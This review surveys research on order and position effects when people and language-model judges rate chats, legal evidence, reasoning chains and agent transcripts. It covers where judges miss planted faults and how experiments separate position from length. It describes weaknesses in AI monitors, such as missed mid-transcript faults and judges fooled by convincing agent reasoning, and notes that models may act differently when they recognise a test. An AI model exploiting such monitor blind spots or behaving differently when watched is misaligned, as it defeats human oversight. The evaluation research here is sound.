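
The closest evidence comes from researchers who collected ratings of both individual turns and the whole conversation. Most of it dates from 2021 and 2022, when chatbots were far weaker and the conversations were short.

Smith and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with one of four bots for six turns. The workers marked every reply as it arrived, for example as human-like or not, and rated the bot from 1 to 5 at the end. In a regression, marks from later turns tended to predict the final rating better, which the researchers interpreted as a possible recency bias.

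There are other explanations. The first exchange was usually a greeting, which reveals little about a bot, and faults such as repetition can only show up later. The marks may also reflect the worker's general opinion of the bot. Someone who is already annoyed when they reach turn 5 may mark turns 5 and 6 harshly and give a low final rating for the same reason. The late marks would then predict the rating well even if the late replies had no special influence on it.

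The two kinds of rating also differed in how well they separated good bots from bad ones. Smith and colleagues compared a bot they expected to be better with three others, on three questions each. In all nine comparisons, the final 1-to-5 rating favoured the expected winner more often than the turn-by-turn marks did. This may be partly because a five-point scale can record more than a yes or no.

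Results changed again when workers compared two bots directly. One test compared a bot trained on conversations with a version without that training. Workers who chose between two possible replies while chatting picked the trained bot as more human 84% of the time after the first turn. Workers who read two finished conversations picked it only 54% of the time. Smith and colleagues suspect that nonsensical replies are obvious to the person talking to the bot but easier to miss when reading a record. In another test, between a bot with longer replies and one with shorter replies, readers separated the two better than chatters did when asked which bot they would rather talk to. Chatters compared single replies and readers compared whole conversations, so these figures can't isolate the effect of taking part in the chat.

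Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, studied somewhat longer conversations. Their main set held 687 spoken chats between real users and a social chatbot, averaging 11.7 turns. Users rated their own chats. An annotator later marked each reply as acceptable or not and rated the whole conversation. The researchers report that turns in the latter part of a conversation affected the overall rating more, but they don't say by how much. They also found that the average of the turn marks matched the annotators' overall ratings reasonably well and the users' own ratings poorly.

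A follow-up paper, *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022), quantified that second finding. The average turn mark had a correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' overall ratings and 0.16 with the users', where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers note that annotators could reread the conversation, while users may have forgotten the early parts of a spoken chat. Annotators who worked from a written transcript also couldn't hear the user's tone of voice.

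The gap probably overstates how differently the two groups weigh turns. The annotators supplied both the turn marks and the overall rating, so a strict annotator would be strict in both, and this alone raises the correlation. A fairer comparison uses the mood of the user's utterances, which software estimated from the words and the voice. The average mood correlated at 0.48 with the annotators' ratings and 0.38 with the users', a much smaller gap.

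People who only read a conversation can also give its ending more weight. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022), crowdworkers read 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five workers judged each conversation. They first rated three selected replies, then rated the whole conversation on a new page and could not go back. A successful recommendation in the final turn affected their overall impression more than the earlier turns did. When workers explained their ratings, 10.8% of the comments mentioned success at the end.

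This result alone does not show a bias, because the workers could be responding to the outcome rather than to its position. The purpose of the conversation was to find a film, so if the person accepts a recommendation in the last turn, the search succeeded. Support transcripts have the same problem, because the refund or the fix usually comes near the end.

None of these dialogue studies moved a flaw to a different point in the conversation while keeping the rest the same. An experimenter could do this with the opening-hours mistake by randomly assigning readers to an early or late version. Asking some readers for a score after every turn and others for one score at the end would also test Hogarth and Einhorn's central prediction. The main obstacle is the reading time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of readers who catch the mistake, the experimenter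 would need about 390 readings of each version. At 20 minutes a transcript, a single comparison would take 260 hours of reading. This kind of test is much quicker to run on language models. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence moved the stated beliefs of four models further when it came first.

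## Early and late turns: how model judges weigh them

That experiment has the control that the dialogue studies lacked. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the researchers put one short piece of evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten. They kept the other nine items neutral and in the same order, and asked the model for a probability each time. A model that ignored order would give the same answer all four times. Two versions of a model named Ibis0 and two modes of Qwen3 were the only four that gave the evidence more weight at position 1 than they gave it on average at positions 4, 7 and 10.

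Hogarth and Einhorn's theory of human judgment doesn't predict this effect of position. In their equation for yes-or-no questions, a neutral item doesn't change the opinion, so one piece of evidence among nine neutral items should have the same influence wherever it appears. In models, the effect may come from how engineers build and train them.

### Why position can matter to a transformer

Most model judges are transformers, which split the transcript into tokens and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's internal representation with information from other tokens. Models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The representation of turn 16 can therefore include information from turn 4, but not the other way around.

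This gives early text more routes to the verdict. In a simplified model, each of 16 turns is one token and the verdict is the 17th. With one layer, turns 4 and 16 each have a single direct route. With two layers, information from turn 4 can pass through any of 14 positions, and information from turn 16 through only two. With three layers, turn 4 has 105 routes and turn 16 has three. The gap grows with each added layer, and large models have dozens of layers.

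More routes don't guarantee more influence, because the attention along most of them may be close to zero. But Xinyi Wu and colleagues found that the mask biases a model towards the beginning of its input even when the data contain no such bias, and that extra layers amplify the effect, according to MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models*.

Positional encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text, can have the opposite effect. Many common encodings weaken the link between tokens that are far apart. Since the verdict comes after the transcript, this favours the last few turns.

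Training data also affect which positions a model favors. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order tended to begin with the first items, while those trained to recall only the last few items did best on those nearest the end. When GPT-2 learned both tasks together, it recalled both ends of the list better than the middle. After the same training, the Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it started from either end.

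Salvatore and colleagues looked for the source of the early advantage. In many transformers, the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks, attract a large share of the attention even when they carry little meaning. Disrupting these sinks removed the early advantage and harmed recall of the whole list, but it didn't affect recall of the last few items. T5, a model that reads its input in both directions, had no early advantage. An older type of network that reads from left to right did have one, so left-to-right reading may matter more than the causal mask.

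*Beyond Semantics* (2025) also suggests that attention isn't the only cause. The researchers built prompts from random tokens in which one token kept recurring. They ended each prompt with that token and measured the probability the model assigned to each token that had followed it earlier. Because the text had no meaning, only position could favour one earlier occurrence over another. Tokens at some positions received higher probabilities, and which positions these were depended on the model. State-space models, which don't use attention, showed similar effects.

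These are recall tasks, and the models that Salvatore and colleagues trained are much smaller than current judges, but the results show that a transformer can favor early or late text, depending on its training. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) similarly found, in tests across several languages, that the choice of model mattered more than the language, and its results didn't support a general preference for early text.

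### Lost in the middle and its revision

"Lost in the Middle," a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, gave the dip in the middle its name. Using inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, they found that models used information more accurately when it was at the beginning or end of the input than in the middle. Some later researchers, including a group that used inputs of about 100,000 tokens, didn't find the dip.

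Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They argue that an input's length in tokens matters less than how much it fills of the model's context window, the most text the model can process at once. They tested six open models with windows between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens: three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, plus Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B. They put a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of the input and filled the rest with irrelevant text.

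The dip in accuracy for passages in the middle was strongest when the input filled up to half the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the start fell as low as for those in the middle, or lower, while accuracy for passages at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about passages at the end and worst about those at the start.

A transcript of 20,000 tokens fills about 16% of a 128,000-token context window but more than 60% of a 32,000-token one. If the result carries over to judging, a judge with the larger window would be most likely to miss the unchecked refund if it came in the middle of the transcript, while a judge with the smaller window would be most likely to miss it near the start.

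Veseli and colleagues also asked two questions about each passage. For example, one passage said that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The first question, whether Julie is younger than Julian, tests only whether the model can find a sentence, while the second, whether Samantha is younger than Julian, requires it to combine two. When a model answered the first question correctly, its accuracy on the second depended much less on position, and for some models hardly at all. The researchers conclude that position affects reasoning mainly by affecting what the model finds.

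*The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern models can now locate one relevant fact among hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens with almost perfect accuracy, although they struggle to locate the last few items in a list. Difficulty finding the fault does not seem to fully explain position effects, because the position of the evidence changed Ibis0's and Qwen3's answers even though they had only ten short items to read. A strong judge may therefore still show position effects on a 16-turn chat.

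The dip doesn't appear in every search task either. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using retrieved text. Given ten passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of questions correctly when the useful passage came first, 32.3% when it came in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher when the useful passage came first than when it came last.

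### The same evidence judged by people and models

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models weigh evidence in the same cases. The study used six simplified Polish criminal cases from an earlier study of 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Each case had one block of evidence for guilt and one for innocence. Participants rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, either once after both blocks or after each block. The researchers then ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the cases, 720 times per model, with a fresh context for each case and instructions to return only a number.

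| Judge | Average final rating, guilt evidence first | Average final rating, guilt evidence last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave higher guilt ratings when the evidence of guilt came last, which is a recency effect. The extra rating doubled the gap between the two orders for people, as Hogarth and Einhorn's theory would suggest, and also widened it for the models. GPT-5.2 had the smallest gaps. Its raw averages partly reflect which cases came up in each condition, but an analysis that adjusted for the case still found an effect of order. Changes to the prompt didn't remove the effect from either model.

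GPT-4o's final guilt ratings were higher in both orders when it had already given a rating, by 0.70 points with the guilt evidence first and 1.27 points with it last. If the first rating anchored the second, the gap between the two orders should narrow instead, because a model that had read only the evidence for innocence would start low and stay low, even after reading the evidence of guilt. Bessis and colleagues suggest putting an unrelated question between the two blocks, which would show whether the effect comes from rating guilt twice or just from answering twice.

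The study's design can't separate the effect of the evidence's order from the effect of its place in the prompt, since swapping the blocks changes both. This hardly matters for the shop, because a fault that comes late in a conversation also comes late in the prompt. It matters more that each case in the study has just two opposing blocks, with the question right after the second, whereas a support transcript may have many turns between the fault and the question.

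Models can also give recent information more weight than people do. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), GPT and Gemini models chose repeatedly between two options and saw the payoffs after each round. Their choices mostly followed the latest outcome. In one task, two rounds after the better option had paid more, they picked it only 50 to 55% of the time, close to chance. People took more of the earlier rounds into account.

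### When the judge has to answer

Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, compared judgments made while evidence was still arriving with judgments made only at the end. Across many models, they found that question timing produced the opposite bias from the one it produces in people, and that newer models had stronger biases than the models they replaced.

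The criminal cases don't fit either finding. The extra rating strengthened recency in both people and models, and the effect was smaller in GPT-5.2 than in the older GPT-4o. But these are two models from one company, so the decline between them is weak evidence against a trend across many models. Bessis and colleagues also varied timing by adding one rating halfway through, a much smaller change than asking for an opinion after every item.

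*DERELAB* (2026) gives some evidence that models and people differ when they judge step by step. The models had to revise their answers over several turns as new information arrived, such as an exception to a general rule. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, they favoured what they already believed over evidence against it. People who report an opinion after each item usually give more weight to conflicting later evidence. A model judge that rules on each turn of a refund chat might therefore stick too long to an early verdict that the agent is following the procedure, while the shop reviewer would be more likely to overreact to the latest turn.

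The order of the questions can also matter. One of the two exceptions in *DERELAB* was a Gemma 4 model, and the researchers traced its apparent lack of bias to the order of two questions they asked at each turn. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), researchers asked people and two models for several probabilities about the same scenario. Asking about likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true) first changed the models' answers but not the people's. An operator who asks for a list of faults and then a score may get a different score by asking for the score first.

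Giving a model evidence piece by piece can change its final answer, even if it has seen the same material by the end. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) tested this with a language model that had to estimate an unknown curve from a few data points. The model received the points one at a time in different orders, sometimes with a contradictory point midway or late in the series. Its final estimate varied with the order, while a standard statistical method reached the same estimate from the same points every time.

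### Faults early and late in a reasoning chain

Unlike these experiments, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) put faults into an AI system's own output, in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Qwen3-8B answered factual questions, and six models, including Qwen3-8B itself, read the reasoning and judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers inserted four irrelevant sentences at the start or end of the reasoning. In one version all four were true, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days", and in another all four were false, for example with 365 changed to 100.

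This is similar to moving the opening-hours mistake, because the inserted sentences are irrelevant to the answer and no later reasoning depends on them. The table shows each judge's pass rate, the percentage of answers it accepted. The percentage of answers that were actually correct was 44.8%.

| Judge | No insertion | True, at start | True, at end | False, at start | False, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
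| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Every judge accepted fewer answers when the true sentences came at the start. The difference was large for the three Qwen judges and GPT-4o, and very small for Llama3-8B, which accepted nearly everything. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected almost every answer once the sentences were present, so their position could make little difference.

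But the judges penalised early placement about as much for true sentences as for false ones. Averaged over the six judges, the gap between start and end was 14.5 percentage points for true sentences and 12.8 for false ones. An irrelevant opening, even an accurate one, may make the whole chain look off-topic. If so, a judge might also mark down a sound agent run because it opens with useless tool output.

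Tu and colleagues compare the result to the way people dismiss a whole argument after an early mistake. But they didn't test people, and the human experiments with conflicting evidence mostly found that later items counted more. The model judges in their study also gave a verdict immediately, without writing any reasoning, so it is unclear whether a judge that first went through the chain step by step would have the same weakness.

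### Guessing where an agent run failed

A judge that favours early text might blame too early a step when looking for the cause of a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, gave GPT-4o 39 failed runs of an airline support agent and asked it to name the decisive step. In the 32 runs where the agent took at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two 18 times, although random guessing would pick one of them at most a third of the time. The step labelled as decisive usually came near the end, and GPT-4o named it in only six of the 32 runs.

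Part of this comes from the judge and the labels using different definitions of "decisive", rather than from position bias. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up and handed the customer to a human when it could still have completed the task. No single step had made success impossible, so the labeling convention was to mark the point where the agent gave up. The prompt didn't mention this convention, so a judge looking for the original cause of the failure could reasonably name a much earlier step.

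Naagarajan and Streif tested this explanation with another judge, Mistral-Small-24B. On the same set of airline runs, its average guess moved from 28% of the way through the run under the original prompt to 73% once the prompt explained the convention, and its accuracy rose from 5% to 31%. On a second set of runs, from a smaller agent, accuracy rose from 41% to 85%. The short definition removed much of the apparent early bias, though always naming the last step would still have been more accurate, at 67% and 88% on the two sets.

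The same ambiguity could affect the unchecked refund. Two judges could both understand the problem, yet one might name the payment as the faulty step and the other might name the earlier moment when the agent should have checked eligibility.

The tendency to guess early largely disappears when the definition is clear. Naagarajan and Streif also asked Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-7B to find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. On average, the guesses fell 41 to 55% of the way through and the actual errors around 40%, so if anything the judges guessed slightly late.

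### Task, timing or model

GPT-4o gave later evidence more weight in the criminal cases, but stray sentences at the start of a reasoning chain affected it more than later ones did. A fixed bias toward one end of the text can't explain both results, so the effect of position must depend on the task.

The two tasks differ in whether the evidence conflicts. In the criminal cases, two blocks support opposite verdicts. In the reasoning chains and the scientific evidence test, nothing opposes the moved text. Models might therefore favour late evidence when there are two sides and early evidence otherwise. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) provides evidence against such a simple rule. It found that models discounted weak evidence that contradicted stronger evidence they had seen earlier, even when instructed to update their beliefs as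 probability theory requires. The relative strength of the two sides may therefore matter as well.

The timing of the question clearly affects the size of the bias, but in the criminal cases it didn't change the direction. The opposite biases that Cekinmez and colleagues found must therefore depend on something else too, perhaps the kind of evidence or how often the model has to answer.

Models differ in how strongly order affects them, but the differences are hard to predict. GPT-5.2's gap in the criminal cases was about a fifth of GPT-4o's with one rating and a third with two. Even for a single model, the size of the bias can vary a lot with the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 favoured early items fairly consistently, but the effect was about five times as large in some versions of the prompt as in others. A judge's position bias, measured with one prompt,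 may therefore change when an operator rewrites the rubric.

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and Gemma 4 are among the most recent models in these experiments, and companies have released stronger ones since. An operator can test a current judge by making two versions of each of 40 sound transcripts, one with the opening-hours mistake at turn 4 and the other with it at turn 16. Five fresh verdicts on each version would take 400 calls.

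## Missed flaws: position, length or missing evidence

If a judge in that test catches the mistake more often at turn 16 than at turn 4, position must be the reason, because the two versions are otherwise the same. Most published results on missed flaws lack this control. Without it, what looks like an order effect can arise because the transcript is long, the judge's prompt leaves out the evidence, or the flaw only shows up when the judge compares two turns.

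### Longer inputs

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji et al., 2025) tested how the length of a source text affects the accuracy of model judges. Each judge read a question, a source text and two answers, then picked the better answer. The source texts were up to 128,000 tokens long, with 150 tests in each of seven length bands. Below 1,000 tokens, most of the four judges did well, and the best was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%. None recovered consistently at greater lengths, and at 128,000 tokens Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on a reasoning task.

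The 0% score is below the 50% expected from random choice, although the researchers describe it as no better than random. With long inputs, the judges often failed to follow the required answer format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict, so part of the decline probably reflects unusable output rather than missed evidence.

A curve like this could also come entirely from position. Suppose a judge reads only the first and last 1,000 tokens well, and the passage it needs is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. The passage would always fall in those parts of a 2,000-token text, but less than 2% of the time in a 128,000-token text. Accuracy would then fall sharply as texts got longer, even though length itself had no effect. An experiment has to vary both length and position to separate their effects.

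Transcript length still reduces the accuracy of some models tested in 2026. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave seven model judges agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, with the relevant detail always at the midpoint. Two judges that were near-perfect on short transcripts were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-transcript scores did not predict this. The average over all seven fell smoothly as transcripts got longer, but no single judge followed that curve. In *Classifier context rot*, frontier models missed flagged actions more often in very long agent transcripts, and most often when the action was in the middle.

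### Flags on faults the judge can't see

A judge can also appear to detect faults that it cannot see. The usual measure is recall, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall, so the experimenter also needs to know how often it flags the same runs without the fault.

Mohammadi measures this with paired discrimination. Each faulty run is a copy of a correct run, its clean parent, with one fault added:

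paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged.

Suppose two judges each read 20 runs with the unchecked refund and the 20 clean parents.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean parents flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 (75%) | 14 (70%) | 0.05 |
| Second | 12 (60%) | 1 (5%) | 0.55 |

The first judge has the higher recall, but the fault hardly affects what it does. The second is far more useful to the shop.

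In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, received only the customer's request and that reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the transcripts with these faults, depending on the kind, including 74% of those in which the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility. It flagged the fault-free originals equally often because the text it received was identical, so its paired discrimination, or ability to tell a faulty transcript from its original, was zero.

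The differences in recall between kinds of fault had nothing to do with detection either. The judge tended to flag replies that announced a refund. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in three scenarios where the agent correctly passed the case to a human. A skipped check can only be inserted into a run that ends in a refund, so that fault had high recall. When Mohammadi reran the test on newer serving software, recall on the four kinds fell to between 20% and 26%, while discrimination stayed at zero.

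The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. Its discrimination fell from 1 to 0.69 when it still saw every step but was told to judge only the reply.

An operator can cause the same problem by trimming long transcripts. A judge that receives only the last ten turns will miss every fault that isn't visible in those turns. The results will look like a strong recency effect even if the judge has no bias.

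Mohammadi's results also contain a pattern that is easy to mistake for an order effect in which the judge neglects endings. The judge that checked each step caught every wrong tool call, invented argument, skipped check and wrong refund amount, all of which were in the middle of six-step runs. It caught only 18% of the invented promises, such as a courier who would collect the item tomorrow, and these were always in the last step. But it caught one of the four invented promises, an apology voucher, all eight times, and the other three only once in 42 runs in total. Position can't explain that difference, because all four were in the same step.

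Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the method to agents that work with electronic health records. Ghafouri planted 416 faults of eight kinds, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test, and ran six open-weight judges. The table shows the averages when Ghafouri told the judges to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
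|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Discrimination across all faults reached 0.75 with the full transcript. A more general instruction made little difference to the answer-only judges. With that instruction, they flagged 56% of the clean runs. In the shop's queue of 40, a judge with that rate would flag about 22 of the 39 transcripts without the unchecked refund.

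More evidence did not always help. Judges who saw the agent's reasoning were worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a value from the record, perhaps because the reasoning sounded convincing. Ghafouri also read 40 verdicts in which judges had passed such runs. In nine, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. A better view of the evidence would not have changed these nine verdicts, because the judges had already found the fault.

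The skipped laboratory test is the closest match to the shop's unchecked refund. Judges with the full transcript flagged 95% of the runs that lacked the test. Ghafouri reports discrimination of at most 0.74 for missing steps, which implies that the judges also flagged at least a fifth of the clean parent runs. The agents had at most eight rounds per task, so these rates may overstate how well judges do on long runs.

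### Faults that lie between turns

Some flaws can only be seen by reading several turns together. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a customer of a food-ordering agent asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent's next reply is safe depends on what the customer ordered earlier. In another case, the customer asks the price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the agent to confirm "my order", which refers to something three turns back.

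The study covers a deployed agent, but the conversations come from a test generator, not customers, and each has five to nine user turns. In one batch, human readers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic judge caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the judge caught none. The researchers rate the judge as moderately good at finding faults visible in one turn, such as a reply in the wrong language, and as poor to useless at finding faults that only show up when turns are compared.

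The zero is weak evidence of what the judge can detect, because the final pass or fail didn't depend on its scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule. The judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations, but none of them caused a conversation to fail. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step. The scoring form had no category for either, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice".

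Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects these defects but the system discards its observations. The system clearly does discard them, but the evidence that the judge detects real defects is weaker. It wrote a note about the cart or confirmation step for 52% of the conversations. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations from the same test generator, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. Unless the two samples differed a great deal, many of the judge's notes were false alarms. The notes couldn't be checked against defect-free originals, so they have the same weakness as recall.

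The two people agreed on only eight defective conversations, so careful readers miss flaws too. A comparison between a model judge and one human reader will count some real flaws that the judge found as false alarms, because the reader missed them.

A fault between turns is hard to use in a study of order because moving one of the two turns also changes the distance between them. If the experimenter moves the allergy from turn 3 to turn 12 and leaves the cart at turn 2, the gap grows from one turn to ten. A drop in detection might come from the later position or from the longer gap.

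### When failures show late

Evidence of failure in real transcripts tends to be sparse and to appear late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models rate how relevant each turn was to the outcome in failed conversations and agent runs. In customer support, only 4.7% of turns received a high average rating, and the first of them came 73% of the way through on average, around turn 12 of a 16-turn chat. Across all five datasets, the share of highly relevant turns ranged from 4.7% to 11.3%, and the first appeared 59% to 84% of the way through.

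When most of the flaws in a test set come late in the transcripts, a judge that favours late turns looks better than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 flaws come in the last third of their transcripts. A judge that catches 90% of those flaws and 30% of earlier ones finds 78, while a judge that catches 75% of flaws wherever they are finds 75. If the flaws were spread evenly, the first judge would find 50 and the second would still find 75.

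The first judge may be the better choice for a team whose agent makes most of its errors late. It becomes a bad choice if the early errors do more harm, or if an update to the agent makes errors occur earlier. A single accuracy figure from past transcripts would not reveal either problem. In the failed airline runs, always naming the last step was a hard strategy to beat because the errors there also tended to come late.

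The late positions are uncertain. The ratings came from model judges, which may favour late turns, so this bias may explain some of the pattern. A turn can also be highly relevant because it reveals a failure that began earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 88 failed runs to the point where the trouble started and compared it with the step that human labellers had called decisive. The two coincided in 40 runs. In 37 the trouble started earlier, by a median of three steps, and in 11 it started later. Finding where the customer was let down and working out how to fix the agent may therefore require a reviewer to look at different parts of the transcript.

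### Planting one flaw in one known turn

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing where the flaw goes. In *RankJudge*, Tang and colleagues have a model plan two conversations about the same document, turn by turn. The plan for the worse conversation specifies which turn will contain the flaw and how it should appear. That turn has to match the others in tone and length. More model calls then check that the plans make sense, that the flaw appears only in the chosen turn, and that the document supports every other claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed these checks.

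The researchers generate the better and worse conversations separately, because if the two differed only at the planted flaw, a judge could find it by comparing the texts. Both conversations include the same kind of test. If the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the better conversation also asks something the document can't answer, and the assistant admits that the document doesn't have the answer.

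That is a sensible way to rank judges, and requiring them to name the flawed turn exposes lucky guesses, but it is less suited to measuring the effect of position. Two of the seven flaws, contradicting an earlier claim and forgetting an earlier instruction, can't occur in the first turn. Judges also caught invented answers and needless refusals far more easily than a failure to ask for clarification. A difference between early and late turns could therefore come from the mix of flaws in those turns rather than from their position.

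The filtering might also hide a position effect. It removes pairs on which every judge gave the same verdict, then the hardest 5% of the rest. This clears out mislabelled pairs, along with pairs that don't help to rank the judges because all of them were right or all were wrong. But if every judge missed flaws in a certain position, the filtering would also remove the pairs that showed this.

### A clean placement experiment

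The opening-hours mistake suits a cleaner test because it fits in one exchange and nothing else depends on it. A full version of the experiment might look like this:

| Part of the design | Setting |
|---|---|
| Sound transcripts to start from | 40 |
| Length | 16, 64 and 256 turns |
| Position of the exchange | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through |
| Content of the exchange | wrong opening hours, or the right ones |
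| Fresh verdicts on each version | 5 |

That makes 6,000 calls. Several lengths are necessary because, at a single length, moving the mistake away from the start always moves it closer to the end. Turn 14 is almost the last turn of a 16-turn chat but near the beginning of a 256-turn one. If detection depends on the distance from the end, detection rates should differ sharply between the two chats.

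The clean parent needs the same question about opening hours at the same turn, with a correct answer, because an interruption can affect the verdict even if everything in it is true. This happened in the reasoning-chain experiment by Tu and colleagues. The acceptance rate was lower after false sentences than after true ones, by 2.5 percentage points when the sentences were at the start and 4.2 when they were at the end. These small differences are unsurprising, since the falsehoods were irrelevant and gave the judges no reason to reject an answer. Subtracting one rate from the other would work the same way for a mistake that matters.

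The judge also needs to know the real opening hours, which should be in its instructions at a fixed place in the prompt. If they appeared only in a tool result at turn 2, moving the mistake would also change its distance from the evidence. The scoring form should have a category for wrong information. Since judges caught one invented promise every time and three others almost never, the experimenter should use several mistakes and put each one in every position.

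Asking a judge to list faults with turn numbers, as well as give a score, would show whether it misses early mistakes or gives them less weight. The judge has missed an early mistake if it never lists it, and has given it less weight if it lists the mistake whether it comes early or late but deducts less when it comes early.

The five verdicts on one version aren't independent, so the margin of error depends mostly on the number of transcripts. If the effect of moving the mistake varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, a study needs about 125 transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points, so 40 transcripts would be too few.

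No published study seems to combine all of this on AI transcripts. *Classifier context rot* moved a planted action through agent transcripts but measured false alarms only roughly. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) came closest to the full design in *Long-form RewardBench*, but they used single long responses. They took 100 prompts, generated responses of eight lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and inserted a factual error or a harmful phrase at different points. The better response in each pair got a correct or harmless insertion at the same point. One insertion point per 1,000 tokens gave 36 combinations of length and position, and 7,200 pairs in all.

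In one study, length and error position affected two judges differently. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than errors at either end. Length had much less effect on the other judge, a reward model that returns only a number, but it caught late errors more reliably than early ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports a mixture of the two position patterns in financial documents, where models found errors best near the end, next best near the beginning and worst in the middle.

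Huang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned its preference for endings from its training data. It trained on pairs of texts that share a prompt and differ only after it, so the useful information was always in the later part. If Huang and colleagues are right, a reward model trained on whole transcripts that differ from the first turn should show less of the bias.

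## The order in which transcripts and scoring options are listed

The most direct evidence on comparing long AI transcripts comes from a 2026 study by Achu Menon, in which two Anthropic models picked the more realistic of two transcripts. Moving a transcript from first to second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and by 7 to 9 points when Claude Opus 4.5 was. An operator who always put the new version of an agent second could easily mistake this effect for an improvement.

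### Two long transcripts in one prompt

In each pair, one transcript came from a simulated test of an AI model and the other from real use. Developers want tests to look real because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Some developers measure realism by how often a judge finds a test transcript more realistic than a real one.

Menon used ten test transcripts, five from each of two kinds of test, and ten real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Menon cut off the test transcripts at 75,000 characters, and the real ones were shorter. Each judge compared every test transcript with every real one three times in each order, making 300 comparisons per kind of test.

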